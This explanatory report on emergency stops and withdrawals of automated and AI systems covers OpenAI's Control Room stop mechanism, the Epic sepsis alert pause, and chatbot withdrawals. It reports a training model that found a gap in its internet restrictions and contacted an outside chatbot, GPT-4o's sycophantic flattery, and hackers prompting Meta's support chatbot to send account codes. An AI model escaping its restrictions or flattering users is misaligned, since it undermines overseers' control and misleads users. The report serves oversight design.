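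Restarting in stages prevents the overload that slowed recovery at Google and OpenAI. After the London power failure, electricity returned to the data halls at 08:20 local time, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed repair. Engineers kept services off until the storage was sound, then began to readmit traffic gradually at 11:45. Most customers' work had recovered by 13:08, a little over six hours after the outage began. Meanwhile, work diverted from the failed site had overloaded neighbouring sites, which therefore needed protection too.

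Requests also pile up while an AI agent is stopped. If refund requests arrive at 120 an hour, stopping the refund agent for three hours would leave 360 waiting. If the agent can handle 240 an hour, it would need three more hours to catch up, because new requests would keep arriving. Running it at full speed from the start would also repeat any remaining fault at twice the usual rate. It would be safer to release a small batch, check the results, and then increase the pace.

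### Failing open and failing closed

A control can fail while the system it governs is still running. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether work then continues without the control (failing open) or stops until the control is back (failing closed).

Cloudflare uses machine-learning models to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update gave the software around those models a corrupted file, and the software stopped passing traffic. Customers' websites suffered significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare concluded that the software should have failed open, using a set of checked default values and letting visitors through. At worst, bot detection would have been less accurate for a while, which is a much smaller problem than websites failing. Failing open still carries a risk, because an attacker who can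 make the control crash also gets past it.

Failing closed is the better choice when unchecked work could do more harm than an interruption. OpenAI chose this for Control Room, its system for stopping AI models in its research. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, models refuse every request if Control Room goes down, even through sabotage. A runaway experiment therefore cannot keep using the models by disabling Control Room.

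The drawback is that a fault in the control itself now stops everything. If the control were down 0.1% of the time, all the work that depended on it would be idle for almost nine hours a year. That is easier to accept in research, where no customer is waiting, than in a service people rely on.

A middle course is to "fail stale", which means carrying on with the last settings that worked. traeai's *Code Orange*, a summary of changes that Cloudflare made in 2026, lists this option alongside the other two. Failing stale would suit the bot-detection models, but it would be dangerous for a stop control because the last setting that worked would normally be permission to run.

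Parts of the same system may need to fail in different ways. After its June outage, Google decided that its quota check should fail open, since the worst likely result is that a customer exceeds its allowance for a while. The same program also checks whether customers have permission to make a request, and skipping that check could expose other people's data. The refund agent's payments should fail closed, but if the retailer also uses a model to sort requests by urgency, staff can handle them in order of arrival when that model breaks.

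### Stop times in 2026

On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the end of the company's repair programme. The main change was a system called Snapstone. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), it introduces new settings gradually by default and checks the network's health along the way. This should contain the kind of error that caused both outages in 2025. But a gradual rollout would also slow down an emergency stop, so an organisation that uses gradual rollouts still needs a fast route for emergencies, limited to commands it has already tested.

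Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February to a change made under the same repair programme. Engineers were trying to automate a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet addresses from the network.

OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping AI models, on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Each research job, such as a training run or a test, gets an identification number. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the job sends this number whenever it asks a model for output, and the software running the model checks with Control Room before it answers. Once somebody has stopped the job, the software refuses all further requests from it.

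In OpenAI's system, a job needs continuing permission to run, and a stop takes that permission away. This reverses the usual arrangement, used in Google's red button, where an instruction had to reach every server before the fault stopped. The 35-second delay comes from a cache of permissions, which OpenAI needs because of the volume of requests. The company says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

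OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers write and often change the code for their own jobs, and a bug in that code could disable a switch placed there. All research jobs get model output through the same few programs, so a check there covers them all. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also continually searches for models running without the check, whether by accident or on purpose.

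Control Room covers research only. OpenAI says it can also quickly withdraw the models its customers use, but it has not given a time. A business that builds its refund agent on an OpenAI model therefore can't count on the 35 seconds and needs its own switch.

The figure also leaves out the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were then unsure whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

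If the reviewer had immediately ordered a stop through Control Room, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the first contact. Control Room can also act on an order from the monitoring system in sufficiently severe cases, which removes the human delay. OpenAI has not said how long such an order takes to arrive after a problem begins. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time.

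## A hospital sepsis alert: deciding to switch off a tool that fails gradually

Knight's router went wrong at a known minute, and a connected limit would have stopped it almost at once. But a model that estimates medical risk can get worse over weeks while its output looks much the same. In April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital had to decide whether to keep using such a model.

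Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, built the model to warn staff about sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal if treated late. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and at Michigan a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. A nurse or doctor then had to examine the patient and decide what to do.

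### The pause in April 2020

Nurses noticed the problem first. They reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's clinical AI committee then switched the alerts off, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 also causes fever, so fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, although nobody had changed the software.

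The published accounts don't describe a replacement for the alerts. Staff presumably relied on their own judgement, as they already did for every diagnosis, so the hospital didn't have to build a fallback.

It is less clear that the model had become less accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. It compared the weeks beginning 21 days before and 21 days after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43% and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not check whether they were.

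The pause was probably reasonable either way, because even accurate alerts do harm when staff get more than they can answer. However, Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, co-wrote both papers, so the account comes partly from someone who made the decision.

### A weak model before the pandemic

The model had performed poorly at Michigan well before COVID-19, but the hospital's researchers didn't publish that result until June 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers calculated the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found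 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays in all, of which about 12% involved sepsis. In most of those sepsis cases, clinicians had given antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases that they had not treated promptly, or about one in 38 flagged stays.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. It also said that each hospital has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. The dispute was partly over definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, which makes a model look better if it merely follows what clinicians already suspect. In a later test that used only data from before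 patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

These results show that any trigger based on change can miss a model that is consistently poor. Michigan's alerts were steady in 2019, but the model was poor throughout. Only testing its accuracy on the hospital's own patients before launch would have revealed that.

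### The model and its oversight in 2026

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly double the earlier figures. Michigan had the lowest result on both measures.

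The new version is an improvement, but most of its alerts are still false, and the study did not measure whether it saves lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Michigan had resumed using the original at some point after the pause, since it was producing live alerts there until the hospital switched to the new version in November 2024.

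Oversight has improved less evenly. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a practical guide for laboratories, recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspend a tool temporarily when it threatens safety, and retest it where necessary before reactivating it. Together, these steps are close to a full stop control. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), written for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory. Without data on how a tool is performing, it is hard to set a sensible stop threshold.

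### What to watch when outcomes arrive late

A fall in accuracy is the obvious trigger for switching off a medical model, but accuracy is slow to measure because the hospital has to wait to see which patients develop sepsis and which recover. In the 2026 validation, patients with sepsis typically stayed in hospital for between 6 and 11 days. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, the wait is at least a month.

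Treatment also distorts the measured accuracy of alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent the illness, it looks like a false alarm in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. A tool that was right one time in five would appear to be right about one time in fourteen. A hospital that relied on such figures might switch off a tool whose alerts were preventing illness.

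Earlier signs are therefore useful, though less direct. The earliest is a change in the inputs, which can come from a new laboratory test, a merger with another hospital or a new disease. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for intensive-care patients whose accuracy fell suddenly after a hospital replaced its data software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Hospitals usually know about such changes beforehand, so they can check every affected model before the change goes live.

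Hospitals can measure alert volume every day without needing a diagnosis. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides among its practical warning signs. Hospitals can also track an outcome that arrives sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days, as an early warning (a "canary") of a fault.

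### A control chart for the alerts

A control chart suits sepsis alerts better than a fixed cap like the limits on trading systems, because a normal but busy winter week could exceed the cap. The chart compares each new figure with the usual variation. The hospital calculates the average over a stable period and the standard deviation, which measures how far the weekly figures typically stray from that average. It then draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average. A figure outside the limits is unlikely to be ordinary variation.

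The weekly figures that Wong, Cao and colleagues published are enough to draw a control chart. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.0% of patients had an alert each day, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. Setting the limits three standard deviations either side of the average puts them at 7.7% and 10.3%. For the number of alerts, the average is 921 a day and the same method gives an upper limit of 1,047.

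| Week beginning | Alerts per day | Above 1,047? | Share of patients | Above 10.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier weeks | 863–983 | No | 8.5–9.6% | No |
| Day 0 (first case) | 921 | No | 9.4% | No |
| Day 7 | 911 | No | 10.6% | Yes |
| Day 14 | 1,042 | No | 15.2% | Yes |
| Day 21 | 1,363 | Yes | 20.5% | Yes |
| Day 28 | 1,478 | Yes | 22.8% | Yes |

The share of patients with alerts crossed its limit two weeks before the number of alerts did, because the falling number of patients in hospital hid the change in the count. A chart of the share would have given a signal at least a week before Michigan's pause. However, these figures combine 24 hospitals. A single hospital's numbers vary more, so its limits would be wider and the signal might come later.

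The signal is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The rest of the rise, to more than 20%, could be due to sicker patients or to COVID-19 making the model less accurate.

If the hospital recalculates the average every month, a gradual rise will pull the limits up with it and may never cross them, so the baseline should stay fixed until somebody approves a new one. The lower limit also matters because nurses will complain about too many alerts but are unlikely to complain about too few, which can mean that the model has stopped recognising sepsis.

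### How likely a fault must be

How much evidence a committee should require before pausing a tool depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. If it waits for proof, it will leave a faulty tool running for weeks, and if it pauses at every odd figure, it will keep interrupting a sound one.

Let *p* be the probability that the tool is faulty, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm that a justified stop avoids, with *C* and *H* covering the same period. Stopping is a mistake only if the tool is sound, and continuing is a mistake only if it is faulty. The expected costs are:

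*cost of stopping = (1 − p) × C*

*cost of continuing = p × H*

Stopping is better when *p × H* is greater than *(1 − p) × C*. Adding *p × C* to both sides gives *p × (H + C) > C*, so the committee should stop when:

*p > C / (H + C)*

The 2021 validation gives a rough figure for *C*. The original model found 183 untreated cases that could have been treated promptly in about 45 weeks, or four a week. That is probably too high, since it assumes that staff would have acted on every alert in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a faulty model would delay urgent care for 12 other patients a week by keeping nurses busy with false alarms. The threshold is then 4 / (12 + 4) = 25%, so the committee should pause the alerts if it puts the chance of a fault above 25%, even if it thinks the model is probably fine.

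It also needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose the model is faulty in 20 weeks out of 1,000, and the chart gives a signal in 90% of faulty weeks and 3% of sound ones. The chart would then give 18 signals in faulty weeks and about 29 in the 980 sound weeks, so the chance of a fault after a signal is about 38%. This is above 25%, so the committee should pause.

The answer changes if the tool saves lives. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a different sepsis model, COMPOSER, over five months. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5% died, compared with an expected 11.4% without the model. That is 22 fewer deaths than expected, or about one a week. The expected figure is a statistical forecast with a wide margin of error (9.8% to 13.0%), so the true benefit could be much smaller.

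If the committee takes the estimate as it stands and gives one death the same weight as 36 delayed treatments, *C* becomes 36. With *H* still at 12, the threshold rises to 36 / (12 + 36) = 75%. The 38% signal no longer justifies a pause, and the committee should investigate urgently with the alerts still on.

The weight given to a death is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the formula. *H* is also easy to overestimate. A good model with a partial fault may still do more good than harm. Switching it off would then avoid no net harm, so no value of *p* would justify doing so, and the hospital should repair or restrict the model instead.

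### Responses short of switching off

The committee has several choices between leaving the tool alone and turning it off.

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Staff can look up the score, but it no longer interrupts them or starts any action automatically | The score is still informative, but there are too many alerts |
| Fewer sites | Alerts continue only in wards or hospitals where checks are satisfactory | The fault affects some groups of patients |
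| Silent running | The model calculates scores, but clinicians don't see them | The alerts may be doing harm, and the hospital needs data to find out |
| Off | The model stops calculating | The input data are corrupt, or nobody will use the results |

Limiting the tool to fewer sites would have made some sense in 2020. In the 24-hospital study, the share of patients with alerts generally rose in larger hospitals, but the pattern was mixed in smaller ones. A hospital group with one switch controlling all its sites would have had to leave the tool on everywhere or turn it off everywhere.

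Silent running also lets the hospital measure the tool's accuracy without the distortion that Ansari and colleagues describe, because scores that clinicians can't see can't affect treatment. The four health systems in the 2026 validation ran the original model this way after adopting its successor.

A milder response can be justified on weaker evidence because it does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose that moving the original model to advice only would lose one useful warning a week instead of four, and would still prevent 9 of the 12 delays. The threshold falls from 25% to 1 / (9 + 1) = 10%. A committee could take this step at the first sign of trouble and go further if the evidence of a problem gets stronger.

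Hospitals can also raise the score needed for an alert, or block repeat alerts for the same patient for some hours. Raising the score means missing more cases. Blocking repeats reduces interruptions, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### When clinicians have come to rely on the tool

The main argument against switching the tool off is that staff may no longer work as they did before it arrived. A nurse who expects an alert may check less often for early signs of sepsis, and removing the alert would then leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never introduced it. The 2026 validation provides weak evidence of such reliance. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care.

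There is some evidence from elsewhere in medicine that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found one study that measured this directly. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the difference.

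Sepsis alerts may also do more good than the results for Epic's first model suggest. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced alerts. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that switched on septic-shock alerts in random order, in which the rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alerts and 38.9% without them. The same review reports better results for a different alert for deteriorating patients, which prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet. The benefit probably depends heavily on what staff do after an alert.

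The objection seems weak for the original Epic model in 2020, which found few cases that clinicians had not already treated, so they would have lost little by switching it off. But people can rely on a bad tool as easily as on a good one, and then leaving it on is dangerous too. If nurses wait for an alert, a model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases delays treatment for the patients it misses. Reliance raises both *H* and *C* in the formula, so it doesn't automatically favour keeping the tool.

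The hospital has to prepare the fallback before it switches off the model. Staff need to know that the alerts are off, because otherwise they may take the silence to mean a patient is safe. Before they had AI models, hospitals used simple rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, and a ward could return to those rules at fixed times in each shift. The rules also produce false alarms, so the hospital should check that it has enough nurses to apply these rules. It may not have enough during a surge of patients, and a paper plan for manual checks would then make switching off the model look safer than it is.

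## Customer chatbots: switching off an assistant that people are using

When the hospital in Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, doctors and nurses were still there to care for patients. Customers who rely on a chatbot may have nobody else to ask once it is switched off, especially if the company has cut the staff who used to answer them. Two of the best-known withdrawals, one by a charity and one by OpenAI, differed mainly in what users still had afterwards.

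### Tessa and GPT-4o

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA closed the helpline in May 2023 and planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa instead.

Researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, a narrower job than answering a helpline. Michigan Public (2023) attributes the chatbot's weight-loss advice to AI features added later. When an advocate reported the advice, NEDA dismissed the claim, then deleted its denial once there was evidence, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. NEDA took Tessa down at the end of May. According to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*, this was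 less than a week after NEDA announced that the chatbot would replace its helpline staff.

NEDA was right to withdraw Tessa, because weight-loss advice can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. But it had no equivalent service to replace it. The charity could have run its helpline alongside the chatbot for some months before closing the helpline, which would have cost more but provided a fallback.

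In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that month made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI still had the previous version of the model.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

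The new prompt limited the harm while OpenAI prepared a rollback, which was slower but more reliable. The rollback was safer than Knight Capital's because the older GPT-4o had been serving the same users a few days earlier.

Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns, but user approval is a poor check for sycophancy because people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made it more agreeable.

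A company that uses customer satisfaction as its trigger has the same blind spot. A shop's chatbot that promises refunds against company policy will probably get excellent ratings until the refunds fail to arrive.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. Bad behaviour could block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative, and OpenAI would release some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done this time. These changes should prevent some bad releases, but none of them sets a threshold for withdrawing an update that is already in use.

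### Meta's account-recovery chatbot in 2026

Tessa and GPT-4o did harm through what they told people. In 2026, Meta had to stop a support chatbot that could also act on customers' accounts. The chatbot helped people who had lost access to Instagram, and hackers found they could ask it to send a verification code for someone else's account to their own email address. They could then reset the password and take over the account, unless the owner had set up two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

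Meta said the AI tool itself worked as intended, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security). The fault was in separate code, which failed to check that an email address belonged to the account's owner. An ordinary comparison with the owner's email address would have prevented the attack, however persuasive the hackers were.

According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the attacks began on about 17 April, Meta discovered them on 31 May, and they affected 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* explains that this figure is an upper bound, because the real owners may have requested some of the resets.

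Meta told Nebraska's authorities that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks. It also cancelled every password-reset link that had come through the faulty route. Those links were in-flight actions that hackers could otherwise have kept using after the chatbot was off. Meta then made affected users pass a security check and choose a new password.

The stop was fast, but detection took 44 days. If the attacks had come at an even pace, each day of delay would have exposed up to 460 more accounts. The pace probably rose towards the end, since SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that criminals were sharing videos and instructions.

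The stop may also have been incomplete. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hackers were still taking accounts a day after Meta declared the problem solved. It is unclear whether these were new attacks or earlier ones still under way. Some victims said they could not reach a person at Meta to get their accounts back, according to *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. For them, switching off the chatbot removed both the cause of the problem and the usual way to ask for help.

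Meta paused only the password-recovery tool and left its other AI support running, according to internal documents obtained by the New York Times and described in Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*. That was reasonable as long as the other tools did not rely on the same faulty email check. Meta planned to look for similar faults in its other recovery systems and to repair the check before turning the tool back on.

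### Between on and off

A company has several choices short of a full shutdown. Engineers can build most of them with feature flags.

| Option | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a topic | Software sorts messages by subject and sends, say, refund questions elsewhere | It misses questions that customers phrase in unexpected ways |
| Remove a tool | The assistant still answers but can't pay refunds or reset passwords | It may promise things it can no longer do |
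| Remove a customer group | The assistant is off for some customers, such as children | The company has to be able to identify them |
| Scripted answers | Customers pick from a menu and get fixed text | Scripts can't handle unusual cases and go out of date |
| Handover to staff | A person takes over with the conversation's history | Staff can answer only so many people |
| Earlier version | The previous model or settings return | The old version may share the fault or not fit current policies |

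Removing a tool is the most reliable of these, because ordinary software enforces the block. Removing a topic is less reliable, especially if the company only instructs the model to stop discussing it.

In February 2026, the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths removed one script from its assistant, Olive, and left the assistant running, after Olive had been talking to shoppers about its "mother". Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* suggests that the remarks came from this script, which was several years old and could be triggered when a customer typed something that looked like a birth date. The article also describes pricing errors, which probably had a different cause, so removing the script would not have fixed them. The case is also a warning about using scripted answers as a fallback, since the fault here was in an old script.

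The British delivery firm DPD switched its chatbot off in January 2024 after a customer got it to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. The customer had started experimenting with the chatbot because it couldn't find his parcel. The incident embarrassed DPD but did little harm. Switching a chatbot off completely is easier to justify when the company doesn't yet know how far a fault extends. The company can then restore each function once it has checked it.

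A shop whose assistant invents refund rules would be sensible to remove the refund tool at once and send refund questions to staff. Order tracking could stay on if it reads directly from the delivery records, so staff would have to take over only part of the assistant's work.

### How long the queue gets

Whether a handover to staff works depends on how many people they can answer. Each hour, the queue changes by the difference between the customers who arrive and the customers whom staff can serve:

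*backlog at the end of the hour = backlog at the start + arrivals − staff capacity*

The backlog can't fall below zero. It shrinks only when capacity exceeds arrivals, and if both stay steady:

*hours to clear = backlog ÷ (staff capacity − arrivals)*

Suppose a retailer switches off its assistant at 10:00 on a day when 120 customers an hour are asking for help. Ten staff are available, and each can help six customers an hour, so together they can help 60. At noon, ten colleagues from other departments join them, which doubles capacity to 120 an hour.

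| Hour | Arrivals | Staff capacity | Backlog at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–11:00 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| 12:00–13:00 | 150 | 120 | 150 |
| 13:00–14:00 | 150 | 120 | 180 |
| 14:00–15:00 | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| 15:00–16:00 | 100 | 120 | 160 |
| 16:00–17:00 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 17:00–18:00 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 18:00–19:00 | 60 | 120 | 0 |

The queue peaks at 180 at 15:00 and takes until 19:00 to clear. A customer who joins at 15:00 waits an hour and a half. If the extra ten people had started at 10:00, the queue would have peaked at 60 and cleared by 17:00, so it helps to arrange in advance who will be called on.

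Reducing the number of customers who join the queue can help even more. If half of them only want to know where their order is, they can check an ordinary tracking page instead. The original ten staff could then manage without extra help, and the queue would never exceed 30.

These figures are probably optimistic. Colleagues from other departments work more slowly at first, and some customers who tire of waiting will also phone or write, so staff deal with them twice. Others will give up, which shortens the queue but leaves their problems unsolved. NEDA was in a worse position than any shown in the table, because it had no helpline capacity.

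The retailer also has to decide which customers to help first. People facing immediate harm, such as someone whose account a thief has just taken over, should be at the front, followed by customers with a deadline that day. Customers who received a wrong answer and haven't yet acted on it should come next, because a quick correction may prevent a loss. Everyone else can wait in order of arrival. A short menu can do most of this sorting without AI, although some customers will exaggerate how urgent their problem is.

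Putting urgent cases first needn't delay other customers much. If one customer in ten has an urgent case, staff can help those customers almost at once, and an ordinary customer who joins the queue at 15:00 waits about 98 minutes instead of 90.

A California law signed on 28 September 2026 addresses these waits. When a customer asks for a person, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can enforce it. In the example, ten staff can serve 15 people in 15 minutes. The queue reaches 15 people 15 minutes after the assistant is switched off, so later customers would need appointments.

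The law excuses businesses that can't comply because of unforeseen circumstances or emergencies, including IT outages. It is unclear whether deliberately switching off a faulty chatbot would count. A company that knew it had too few staff would probably struggle to argue that the shortage was unforeseen.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that an earlier draft, which required a connection within five minutes, was too rigid. The final version is looser, and its appointment option gives businesses some flexibility when demand jumps. But a next-day appointment is little help to someone whose account is under attack.

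### Pausing a single conversation

When the danger is limited to one conversation, an operator can pause that conversation and keep the chatbot running for everyone else. A California bill, AB 1988 (the PAUSE Act), would have required such a pause when a user seemed likely to hurt themselves or someone else. The bill covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a social relationship with a user, and excludes chatbots used only for customer service.

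The trigger is a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the operator must judge this from context and can't rely on keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot warns the user that another will lead to a pause, encourages them to seek human support and shows how to reach the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. A second such statement within 72 hours starts the pause, during which the chatbot stops conversing but still displays a supportive message and the lifeline's details.

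A human moderator must then read the exchange in context and decide what to do under the operator's published policy. The moderator might end the pause, suspend the account or notify the authorities, and must record the reasons. The operator may not end the pause until the moderator has done this.

The operator also must not diagnose the user or describe the pause as a punishment, a violation or an enforcement action. Such wording could lead people to expect a penalty for mentioning suicidal thoughts and to hide them next time.

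The bill passed the Assembly but did not become law. On 26 June 2026, its author had the final scheduled Senate committee hearing cancelled.

The bill's supporters argue from experience with crisis counselling. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026) reports the view of the bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, that timely human intervention can greatly reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. That is a good argument for bringing in a person quickly, but a much weaker one for a pause during which nobody arrives. Some users confide in a chatbot because they have no one else to talk to. Losing it in the middle of a crisis could feel like rejection, or send them to a less careful chatbot.

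The bill's first version ended the pause after 20 minutes. In the April 2026 version, the pause lasted until the moderator's review, which had no deadline. Moderators can fall behind, just as customer service staff can. Suppose an operator has 60 pauses an hour at night and four moderators who each review six an hour. The backlog grows by 36 an hour, so after three hours 108 people are waiting and the next person would wait four and a half hours.

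Letting the conversation continue can be dangerous too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) lists deaths to which families or others allege a chatbot contributed, including that of a 23-year-old in Texas after a four-hour exchange. These are mostly allegations in lawsuits, but they make it hard to assume that continuing is the safe default.

Opponents focused on needless pauses and privacy. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned that the bill could apply to speech unrelated to a crisis, and that human review could expose sensitive conversations. The bill's author also told the health committee that the definition might be too broad. Perez makes the related point that stopping an escalator unnecessarily can injure riders.

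California's existing law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, takes a milder approach. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator doesn't have to stop the conversation. This avoids cutting off a user in distress, but the user can ignore the referral and keep talking to a chatbot that is making things worse.

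A better design would probably combine the two. The chatbot would stop producing open-ended replies and instead show fixed, clinician-approved messages with a direct connection to a trained person. If the moderator didn't act within a few minutes, the operator would pass the case to someone else on call. Shops and banks could use the same arrangement, since people in distress write to them too.

### What customers need to know

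AB 1609 forbids large businesses from passing a chatbot off as a human. They must clearly disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. These rules are especially relevant during a partial shutdown, when a customer may move from the assistant to a script and then to a member of staff within one conversation. The law doesn't prescribe a notice for the shutdown itself.

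A useful notice would tell customers which functions are off, how to reach a person, and what has happened to any request they have already made. It should also warn them if earlier answers may be wrong. For example, the retailer could message everyone who asked about refunds that morning. The message could say that staff are checking the answers they received, that they will keep their place in the queue, and that they should wait for confirmation before sending anything back. Customers who have already left the website won't see a banner there, so they need an individual message.

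Speed matters here too. Meta's formal notice to customers is dated 19 June, 19 days after the company discovered the attacks. However, Instagram reportedly began sending affected users password-reset notifications in the first week.

A Canadian case shows that a chatbot's wrong answer can affect customers after they leave the chat. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, and Air Canada refused the refund.

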